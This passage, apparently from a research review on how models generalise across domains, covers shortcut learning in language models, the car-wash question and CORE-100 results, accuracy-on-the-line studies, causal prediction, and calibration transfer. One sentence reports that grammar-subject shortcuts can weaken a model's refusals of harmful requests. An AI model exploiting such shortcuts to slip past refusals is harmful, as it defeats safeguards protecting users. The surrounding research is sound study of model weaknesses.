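With few cases, colour gives the shortest description of the data. With more, the digit's shape does, and that rule also works elsewhere. With more still, memorising the watermarks does, and the rule becomes fragile again. Marty and colleagues found that real networks switched cues as the theory predicts, though only on this partly artificial task. By this account, more data removes a shortcut if the reliable rule predicts better, but adds one if a complicated local cue predicts better still. Collecting cases from more varied sources makes the easy shortcut less accurate, so the model needs fewer cases to stop relying on it.

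### Sentence form as a shortcut

Language models can learn shortcuts from grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" both when asked where Paris is located and when given "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. If most geography questions share a sentence form, the form alone predicts a geographical answer.

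One such case could just reflect a memorised link between Paris and France, so Shaib and colleagues built training data in which they controlled the link between sentence form and subject. They took Wikipedia facts in 17 categories, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and gave each category its own sentence form. They kept the wording vague so that only the grammar indicated the category. In the country sentences, for instance, one name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples, then tested the models' accuracy when a fact appeared in another category's form.

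| Model size | Usual form | Usual form, key words replaced by antonyms | Another category's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning of the key words made almost no difference, while changing the grammar lowered scores by 41 to 54 percentage points. The largest model did better than the smallest (84% against 53%) when the researchers rephrased a sentence within its own category, but its score fell the most when they used another category's form.

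The evidence on finished models is weaker. In sentiment classification, accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo 2 and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o when the form changed from familiar to unfamiliar. But Shaib and colleagues could confirm only for OLMo 2 that the training data included this task. They also counted a form as familiar when the model had already answered correctly with it, so some gap would appear whatever the cause. They tested no reasoning models. They found that links between grammar and subject can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

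### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. In Opper AI's company blog post *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 11 models answered correctly on a single try, and only five did so ten times out of ten. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this failure "salience bias" and quotes answers in which Gemini and DeepSeek list several reasons to walk.

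Walking short distances is a good heuristic as long as you don't need to bring anything too heavy to carry, a scope condition that people rarely state. A model that recommends driving a short distance may have detected that this condition fails, or it may just tend to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these explanations in *The Model Says Walk*.

They began with seven open-weight models, for which they could read off the probability of each answer. Their score is

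s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would be negative and distance would make no difference to it. In all seven models, it instead fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee-shop score (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), only lower down. The constraint shifted the curve but did not act as a gate. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the score was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, which still makes "walk" about 130 times as likely as "drive". The model switched to driving at about 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash.

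GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score also fell as distance increased. It started with only a weak preference for walking (0.9 for coffee 10 metres away), so a modest shift was enough to produce the right answer. These scores are measured before a model writes out any reasoning, so they may understate what it can do when it reasons first.

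### Removing the constraint

For written answers, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios in two versions. In the active version an unstated constraint applies, and in the removed version a small edit lifts it. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can carry. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. The measure is selectivity:

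S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that action when the constraint doesn't apply. A model that always answers "drive" has a seemingly perfect p_A of 1, but its p_R is also 1, so its selectivity is zero. Ten models answered every prompt seven times. The table shows eight of the models, with S calculated before rounding.

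| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the constraint applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the same action after the edit had removed the reason for it, so its correct answers in those 19 look like a default. All ten models applied a missing constraint more often than they overlooked a real one, so a test that includes only versions where the constraint applies overstates how well they all perform. The figure for human raters is also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used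 to decide which scenarios to keep.

Stating the constraint helped the models that had been missing it. Li and colleagues added a relevant clause to the active version, such as one saying that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and compared it with an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's fabric. The relevant clause raised the share of right answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by at most 7 for the models that rarely missed the constraint. They did not test added clauses on removed versions, but a side experiment suggests that stating a condition there can do harm. When GPT-5.4 graded other models' answers with instructions that named the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong. Without that line, it graded all of them correctly.

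General advice in the prompt did little. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, only one reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another prompt told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was missing. It left DeepSeek R1's p_A almost unchanged but raised its p_R by 0.31, so a test with only active versions would have missed the harm.

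Other experiments had made prompting look far more effective. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% by having it set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method worked 100 times out of 100 on its own, but at most 30% of the time inside a longer prompt of the kind used in products. All 100 successful answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, which is some evidence that the model took this constraint into account. But neither experiment included a question where the right answer was to walk, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the method making the model more likely to recommend driving in general.

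### Do stronger models outgrow this?

Models do, to some extent, learn rules that hold only where they were trained. In the CORE-100 scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. DeepSeek improved from 85% with R1 to 96% with V4 Pro.

The opposite error is harder to eliminate. Even the five models with the highest p_A applied a missing constraint 12% to 19% of the time, compared with 10% for the human raters. Newer models are not always better, since R1 is older than GPT-5.4 and far more selective. V4 Pro is more selective overall than R1, but the difference is small enough to be chance. In Opper AI's test, the five models that never failed included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, while GPT-5 failed three times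 in ten. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite may have accounted for the constraint, or it may favour driving by default, as GPT-OSS-120B did.

The results for image classifiers were also mixed. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with a larger network that had first trained on a far bigger collection of photographs. Its average accuracy on pixelated images was 56%, compared with 20% for the earlier network. But among copies that differed only in their random choices, accuracy still varied about nine times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones.

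Li and colleagues collected the CORE-100 answers in July 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better. Higher accuracy on questions like the car-wash one would not be enough to show that they do, because a model that had only become more cautious about everything would improve just as much.

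## Which models hold up in new domains, and can this be predicted?

On many image benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the source domain are also more accurate in new domains, even though shortcuts raise accuracy in the source domain and can lower it elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on new cases from the source domain and on cases from a different one. The two accuracies rose together, often close enough to a straight line to predict one from the other. This relationship is now known as accuracy on the line.

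For 949 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, source accuracy accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on photographs from another collection. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, source accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation on images from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy usually fell in the new domain, but by a predictable amount. Longer training or more source data changed both accuracies but kept a model on the same line relating them. The 2010 bound on target error doesn't predict such a line, because it only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be.

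Miller and colleagues use a simple case to show how a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points with opposite centres, μ and −μ, and spread σ. A linear rule that sorts them along a direction θ (of length 1) has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the target domain, the first centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, the other centre moves to the opposite point, and the spread becomes γσ. The rule's accuracy is now

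Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ)

With thousands of inputs, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero and drops out. That leaves

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

which is a straight line if one plots both accuracies after applying Φ⁻¹, as Miller and colleagues did. With a slope of 0.7, source accuracies of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% become target accuracies of 72%, 82%, 88% and 95%.

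Dropping Δ assumes that the domains differ in a direction unrelated to what the models learned. If the domains differ in a cue that the models use, θ·Δ is not small, and the models that depend most on that cue can lose the most performance.

The line does not hold in some real data. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals in their training set ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The line also doesn't help choose among models with nearly the same source accuracy, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one classifier.

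### What an average can hide

Even a perfect line describes only overall accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests three models on 1,000 patients, and a shortcut from the source hospital is misleading for 300 of them. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the source hospital | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the other 700 patients | 70% | 80% | 90% |
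| Accuracy on the 300 patients | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 patients | 70% | 75.5% | 81% |

Overall accuracy rises consistently with source accuracy, so the hospital would pick model C, even though it is the least accurate of the three for the 300 patients. Such a group can even be the majority, if its accuracy falls slowly as source accuracy rises and everyone else's rises quickly.

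In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method, OODSelect, to search standard benchmarks for groups like this.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the source data and measure their accuracy there.
2. Record which models get each target case right.
3. Choose a subset size *S* and search for the *S* target cases on which source accuracy and target accuracy have the lowest correlation. Each case gets a weight between 0 and 1. The search adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty of λ(S − total weight)² to keep the subset at the chosen size.
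4. Recompute the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subsets found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| Task and target domain | Subset, as a share of target cases | Correlation, all target cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
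|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays, new institution | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments, new demographic group | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects, new photo collection | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wild animals, new camera location | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
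| Objects, sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

A search through so many subsets could find a negative correlation by chance, but that would not explain why it reappeared in fresh models. Random subsets mostly kept a clear positive correlation. The evidence for a reversal is strongest for the X-rays and the comments. In a subset of 50,000 X-rays, 70% of the total, the correlation was still −0.83. For hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may account for the apparent reversal.

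Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to shortcuts. In the X-ray data, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. Wrong labels could also contribute, since a more accurate model disagrees with them more often and so appears to do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues checked that the cases most models get wrong don't produce the same reversal. This shows that difficulty alone isn't the cause, but it doesn't rule out an effect from wrong labels. The X-ray collections also followed different labelling guidelines. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another way a negative correlation can arise, when noisy data combine with features that are irrelevant to the answer.

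MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.3 supports the weaker claim that models with higher source accuracy tend to do somewhat worse on those cases. OODSelect needs correct labels for the target cases, so a hospital can't use it to learn in advance which of its patients are at risk.

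### The argument for causal rules

If models fail because they use cues that merely accompany the answer, one remedy is to use only the causes of the answer. In a causal model, each variable results from its direct causes and some random noise, through a fixed mechanism. A move to another domain may change some mechanisms and leave others alone. If the data include all the causes of *y*, and the mechanism that produces *y* stays the same, then

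p_T(y | causes of y) = p_S(y | causes of y)

however much everything else changes. This is called causal invariance. Among all rules, the best one based on the causes then has the lowest worst-case error over every possible change to the other variables.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The target population differs from the source population in skin tone, which alters one of the symptoms. A rule that uses only the causes works in both populations. If the other symptom is unaffected, adding it may make the rule more accurate, and the rule will still work in both.

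Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability generalises this reasoning. An analyst draws a graph of what causes what, marks the mechanisms that differ between the domains, and works out from the graph which quantities in the target domain the source data can supply. In the skin-cancer example, the probability of cancer given the causes and the unaffected symptom carries over, but the probability given all four features generally doesn't. The graph and the marks have to come from knowledge of the subject. A developer who doesn't know whether the second symptom has shifted still has two candidate rules to choose between.

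Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs causal knowledge, however acquired, to make good decisions across enough domains. In their setting, the agent receives a description of how the domain has changed and must act without retraining. Its regret is the gap between its average result and the best achievable one. If its regret is at most δ for every change in a very broad class, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its decisions alone. For small δ, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows at most in proportion to δ, and when regret is zero the reconstruction is exact.

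The proof finds the points where the agent changes its mind. Suppose treating an ill patient is worth 4 points, treating a healthy one costs 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Everyone in setting 1 has been exposed to a toxin that causes illness with unknown probability *p*, and nobody in setting 2 is ill. A patient comes from setting 1 with probability *q*, which the agent is told. A perfect agent starts treating when the expected gain reaches zero:

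q · (4p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 0

If the agent switches at q = 0.4, then *p* must be 0.5. The observer has learned how often the toxin causes illness just by watching when the agent treats. By repeating this with other changes, the observer learns the rest of the causal model.

The theorem requires robustness to changes in every variable that affects the outcome, and it covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as diagnoses. It doesn't imply that a good rule should use only causes. Fever is an effect of illness, for example, but a doctor can use causal knowledge to judge when it is informative. A doctor who understands that a drug suppresses fever will ignore a normal temperature on a ward where everyone takes the drug, but pay attention to it elsewhere.

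### Tests of causal methods

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz used DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, to test many methods designed for transfer. One was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a way to recode the inputs so that the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Another was risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between training domains. No method consistently beat ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the source data.

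In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested causal features on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, they counted sex, education, marital status and past smoking as causes. A broader "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but can also be affected by it. They classed high blood pressure and high cholesterol as effects.

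In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training and target domains. In seven tasks, models restricted to the clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Their accuracy did not hold up better between domains either, and in seven tasks it fell significantly more than that of models with every feature. Adding known effects of the outcome to the causes improved target accuracy in all five tasks that included such effects. Eight tasks had enough training domains to test IRM, REx and similar methods, and none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

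### Why the results are compatible

The guarantee for causal rules concerns the worst case, and most real shifts are milder. Suppose a rule based on causes is right 80% of the time in every domain, while a rule based on a symptom is right 95% of the time in the domain where it was learned. If the symptom rule falls to 85% in the target domain, it is still more accurate. The causal rule is more accurate only when the symptom rule drops below 80%. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt likewise found that causal features performed better only under strong shifts.

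Under covariate shift, using every feature is correct as long as the source contains every kind of case found in the target, because the most accurate rule for the source is then also the most accurate for the target. Nastl and Hardt suggest that many of their tasks may be close to this situation.

Neither point explains why the causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others. A likely reason is that the assumptions behind the guarantee failed. The data may omit important causes, and a cause may have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that several of Nastl and Hardt's causal features did relate differently to the outcome in different domains, while some non-causal features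 were stable. The paper treats this as a weakness of their study because, on its account, the study tested whether the assumptions hold and not whether causal rules transfer when they do. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They accept the theory but doubt that data like theirs meet its conditions.

These results are also consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which concerns agents that cope with a vast range of known changes. Each of the 16 tasks involved only a particular difference between domains, and a model can handle one such difference without causal knowledge.

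A few labelled target cases can make partial causal knowledge more useful. Kostin and colleagues consider a developer who trains several candidate rules on plentiful source data, each using a different set of features that might be invariant, and then uses the target labels to choose between them. If the best of *M* candidates beats the others by at least Δ in target error, the number of labels needed is on the order of

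log M / Δ

Halving the gap therefore doubles the number of labels needed, and may quadruple it with simple cross-validation. When the gap is too small for the available labels, no method can reliably identify the best candidate. Large shifts tend to widen the gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the domains differ most. These results are for linear regression and assume that the source domain has enough data and covers the target's inputs reasonably well.

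### Predicting target accuracy without labels

Accuracy on the line would let a hospital predict how well a new model will do, but finding the line's slope and height normally requires labelled target cases. Baek, Jiang and colleagues proposed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) to estimate the line from how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow nearly the same line.

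Suppose pairs of models that agree on 80% of source cases agree on 72% of target cases, and pairs that agree on 90% of source cases agree on 82% of target cases. Those points fit the line with a slope of 0.7 from earlier in this section, so a model with 95% source accuracy should have about 88% target accuracy. This estimate assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement, which unlabelled data can't confirm. If all the models learned the same shortcut, they could agree on wrong answers.

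Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, do without target data altogether. They assume that a model likely to transfer will give similar outputs for two X-rays of the same patient and different outputs for different patients. Their score is

STAMP = 1 − (difference within patients / difference between patients)

where each difference is the average squared distance between the model's outputs over 2,000 pairs of images. If it is 0.02 within patients and 0.10 between patients, the score is 0.8.

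Researchers scored 44 chest X-ray models on images from the US National Institutes of Health and compared the resulting ranking with the models' ranking by AUROC on four outside collections. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

| Outside collection | STAMP | AUROC on labelled source images | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
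| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

STAMP ranked the models far better than agreement did, although agreement was designed to estimate accuracy, not to rank models by AUROC. An ordinary test on labelled source images ranked them just as well as STAMP, which is another example of accuracy on the line. STAMP still adds some information, because its rank correlation with target performance was 0.54 after Mahbub and Biswas adjusted for source AUROC and model size. On the pneumonia collection, computing STAMP from only the pneumonia output raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.66.

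The supporting theory assumes that the same image has the same right answer in both domains, that the shift is limited, and that a model's outputs change gradually with its inputs. It also assumes that error in the new domain rises when outputs within a class are more spread out and falls when the classes are further apart, which comes close to assuming that the score works. Two X-rays of one patient may share the hospital's markings, so a model that relies on those markings could get a high score.

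STAMP only ranks models, so its errors are measured in places, not accuracy. On the Vietnamese images, it put three of the 44 models 20 or 21 places from their true rank. Even with a perfect ranking, a hospital would not know whether the top model is accurate enough to use.

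## Does good calibration in one domain carry over to another?

Experiments on people and on language models suggest that calibration carries over only partly from one domain to another. Much of the effect of feedback, on both people and correction formulas, is to lower confidence overall, which helps in a new domain only if confidence is too high there as well. A hospital that can't measure a model's accuracy on its own patients can rely on the model's stated confidence instead only if that confidence is as trustworthy there as it was where somebody checked it.

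### Training people to judge their own certainty

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The quick gain and plateau would make sense if people mostly learned a single adjustment, such as being less sure of everything, rather than a finer sense of which answers to doubt.

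In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019), Babadimas, Boras and colleagues tested transfer on 54 current and recent students of the Australian School of Petroleum in Adelaide. Participants answered each numerical question with a range they were 80% sure contained the true value. One general-knowledge question asked how many countries the Nile crosses, and one petroleum question asked how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal. After a first general-knowledge test, 25 participants received a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. The other 29 received no feedback.

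The trained group's ranges contained the truth 42% of the time before training and 59% afterwards, on new general-knowledge questions. On petroleum questions the figure was 50%. That is a significant rise from the group's own starting point, and the untrained group's results suggest that the petroleum questions were no easier than the others, so about half of the 17-point gain may have carried over. But the untrained group did just as well on the petroleum questions, which suggests that none of the gain carried over.

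The trained group had started slightly lower, so the comparison between groups may hide a real gain. Also, 72% of the untrained participants had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained ones. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was far from complete. They suspect that participants did not recognise that the lesson applied to petroleum questions, even though every test asked for 80% ranges.

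People can also apply what they learn from calibration training where it does harm. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. Both tests asked about city populations in two formats. In one, analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure of. In the other, they judged statements true or false and said how confident they were. Before the course, they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false statements. Afterward they were less confident in both formats, which improved the ranges but worsened their underconfidence about the statements.

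If the course had taught analysts to monitor their own knowledge, their confidence should have risen on the true-or-false statements. Those who improved more in one format should also have tended to improve more in the other, but Kelly and Mandel found no such relationship. This may be because the course warned mostly about overconfidence and told trainees to begin with extremely wide ranges and imagine reasons why their answers were wrong. The study had no untrained group, so practice may account for some of the change.

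After training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across both formats was still 19 percentage points, ignoring direction. An average that counted direction would have made the course look almost perfect, because overconfidence in one format cancelled underconfidence in the other. By that measure, confidence exceeded accuracy by 21 points before training and by only 1 point afterwards.

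### Superforecasters on other tasks

Some people are unusually good at judging probabilities in one field. Thousands of people predicted political events in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community, and the organisers named the top 2% each year "superforecasters". In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and university students a set of unrelated tasks in two surveys.

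One task resembled the problem of a doctor who moves to a hospital where fewer patients are ill. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have HIV and all 10 test positive, but so do 40 of the others. The chance that someone with a positive test has HIV is therefore 10 in 50, or 20%. Among superforecasters, 78% got this right, compared with 49% of ordinary forecasters and 44% of students. Superforecasters also did better on four similar problems, but when they got a problem wrong, they were generally about as far off as others who did. In other tasks, participants put numbers on phrases such as "likely" in sentences on different topics. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges, but the topic affected their numbers about as much as it affected everyone else's.

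Overall, superforecasters were either the best group or tied for best. This is some evidence that good judgment extends beyond one field, but little evidence about whether calibration transfers, because Mellers and colleagues did not measure calibration on the new tasks. The organisers had also picked superforecasters for their forecasting results, so general ability or motivation could explain their success on both kinds of task.

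### Calibration also varies by subject in language models

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked two commercial models from early 2026 how likely their answers were to be correct. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, when the models stated their confidence after answering.

| | Factual questions | Mathematics | Logic |
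|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Someone who had checked Claude only on factual questions would have trusted its confidence too much on logic puzzles. The size of these gaps is partly due to how Kale chose the questions, capping both right and wrong answers at 65% of each sample. In a subject where a model is usually right, such a sample contains a larger share of mistakes than a user would see, so the model looks more overconfident than it is in practice.

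### Three ways to correct a model's confidence

Developers can also calculate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. A language model writes text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The average probability of the tokens in its final answer can serve as a confidence score. This score is often far too high, so developers correct it using answers already marked right or wrong. Three standard methods make this correction without retraining the model.

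Platt scaling replaces a score *c* with

c′ = σ(w · logit(c) + b)

1. Convert each score to log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)). A score of 0.99 becomes 4.6.
2. Choose the numbers *w* and *b* that best predict which of the marked answers are right. This is an ordinary logistic regression.
3. For a new answer, multiply its log-odds by *w*, add *b*, and convert back to a probability with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

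If *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.5, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%, and 80% becomes 55%.

Temperature scaling uses only one number, the temperature *T*. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option before converting the scores to probabilities. The developer divides all the logits by *T*, choosing the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit the marked answers. A *T* above 1 makes the model less confident. With two options, for example, a *T* of 2 turns 99% into 91%. In the two-option case, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with w = 1/T and b = 0.

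The effect can be much larger when there are many options. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and 100,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. A *T* of 1.5 lowers the 99% to 32%, and a *T* of 2 lowers it to 3%. The effect is smaller in real models because they spread the remainder less evenly, but a small change in temperature can still change the probabilities substantially.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. It works as follows.

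1. Sort the marked answers by confidence and note the share that are right at each level.
2. Wherever a higher level has a lower share than the level before it, merge the two and use their combined share.
3. Repeat until the shares never fall, then give each new answer the share for its level.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at each of four confidence levels, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, and gets 5, 4, 7 and 8 right. The drop from 5 to 4 breaks the rule, so the first two levels merge, with 9 right out of 20. The corrected confidences are 45%, 45%, 70% and 80%.

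Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, and neither does Platt scaling if *w* is positive. So they can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy, but they can't make its confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. All three methods also rely on marked answers from the source domain, where a given score may correspond to a different accuracy than in the target domain.

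In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly distorted images, among other shifts. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary test images, but calibration worsened as distortion increased. Good calibration on ordinary images did not reliably predict good calibration on distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally held up better.

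### From easy problems to hard ones

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration can transfer in one direction and fail to transfer in the other. The study used two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and GSMHard, whose problems contain much larger numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, solved 82% of the GSM8K problems and 35% of the GSMHard problems, but its raw confidence was close to 1 on both. The table gives the model's expected calibration error (ECE) after Ma and colleagues fitted a correction on one set and applied it to the same set or the other one.

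| Source of the correction | Target | No correction | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | Easy problems | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Hard problems | Easy problems | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Easy problems | Hard problems | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Hard problems | Hard problems | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A simplified calculation explains most of this. Suppose Llama's raw confidence is exactly 1 on every problem, which is too high by 0.18 on the easy set and by 0.65 on the hard one. A correction fitted on the easy set lowers confidence to 0.82. This is still 0.47 too high on the hard set, but better than the original 0.65. A correction fitted on the hard set lowers confidence to 0.35. This is 0.47 too low on the easy set, a much larger error than the original 0.18.

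More generally, if confidence is too high by *t* in the target domain and the correction lowers it by *s*, the remaining error is |t − s|. The correction therefore helps when

0 < s < 2t

The correction helps only if it lowers confidence by less than twice the amount needed, so one that is too small is still an improvement, but one that is too large can do harm. If confidence in the target domain is already too low, as with the analysts and their true-or-false statements, any reduction makes calibration worse.

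The calculation also fits some of the results for Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba that solved 94% of the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones. It predicts that a correction from the hard set will raise the error on the easy set from 0.06 to 0.24. The error rose to 0.30 with isotonic regression but fell slightly, to 0.05, with temperature scaling. The calculation assumes that all answers have the same confidence score, but real scores differ, and temperature scaling can leave the most extreme ones close to 1.

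Corrections can also fail when moved between models. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's temperature to Llama on the easy problems, Llama's ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.82. The new ECE equals Llama's accuracy, as it would if the correction had pushed Llama's confidence almost to zero. Applying Llama's temperature to Qwen made no difference.

Choosing a different confidence score doesn't remove the problem. Averaging the token probabilities over Llama's whole written solution gives an ECE of 0.05 on easy problems without any correction, but 0.46 on hard ones. A developer who tested only easy problems might conclude that no correction is needed. Another score measures how much the network's predictions change when parts of it are randomly switched off. In a trial on 100 examples from each set, a switch-off rate of 10% gave an ECE of 0.16 on easy problems and 0.31 on hard ones. A rate of 20% gave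 0.58 and 0.14, so the rate that worked better on easy problems worked worse on hard ones.

### Corrections that carry over between subjects

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) report much more successful transfer, even between quite different kinds of question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, they tested a system called RALC on five open-weight models. RALC corrects a confidence score with Platt scaling, then rewrites the answer with phrases such as "probably" to match the corrected score. Three language models stand in for human readers and judge how confident the rewritten answer sounds.

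The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exams), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on one set and applied it unchanged to the others. On average across the models, calibration error fell for every pair of sets and all three confidence scores they tried. The score that worked best came from asking each question 20 times and counting how many answers had the same meaning. The table shows how much the error fell with this score on two of the sets.

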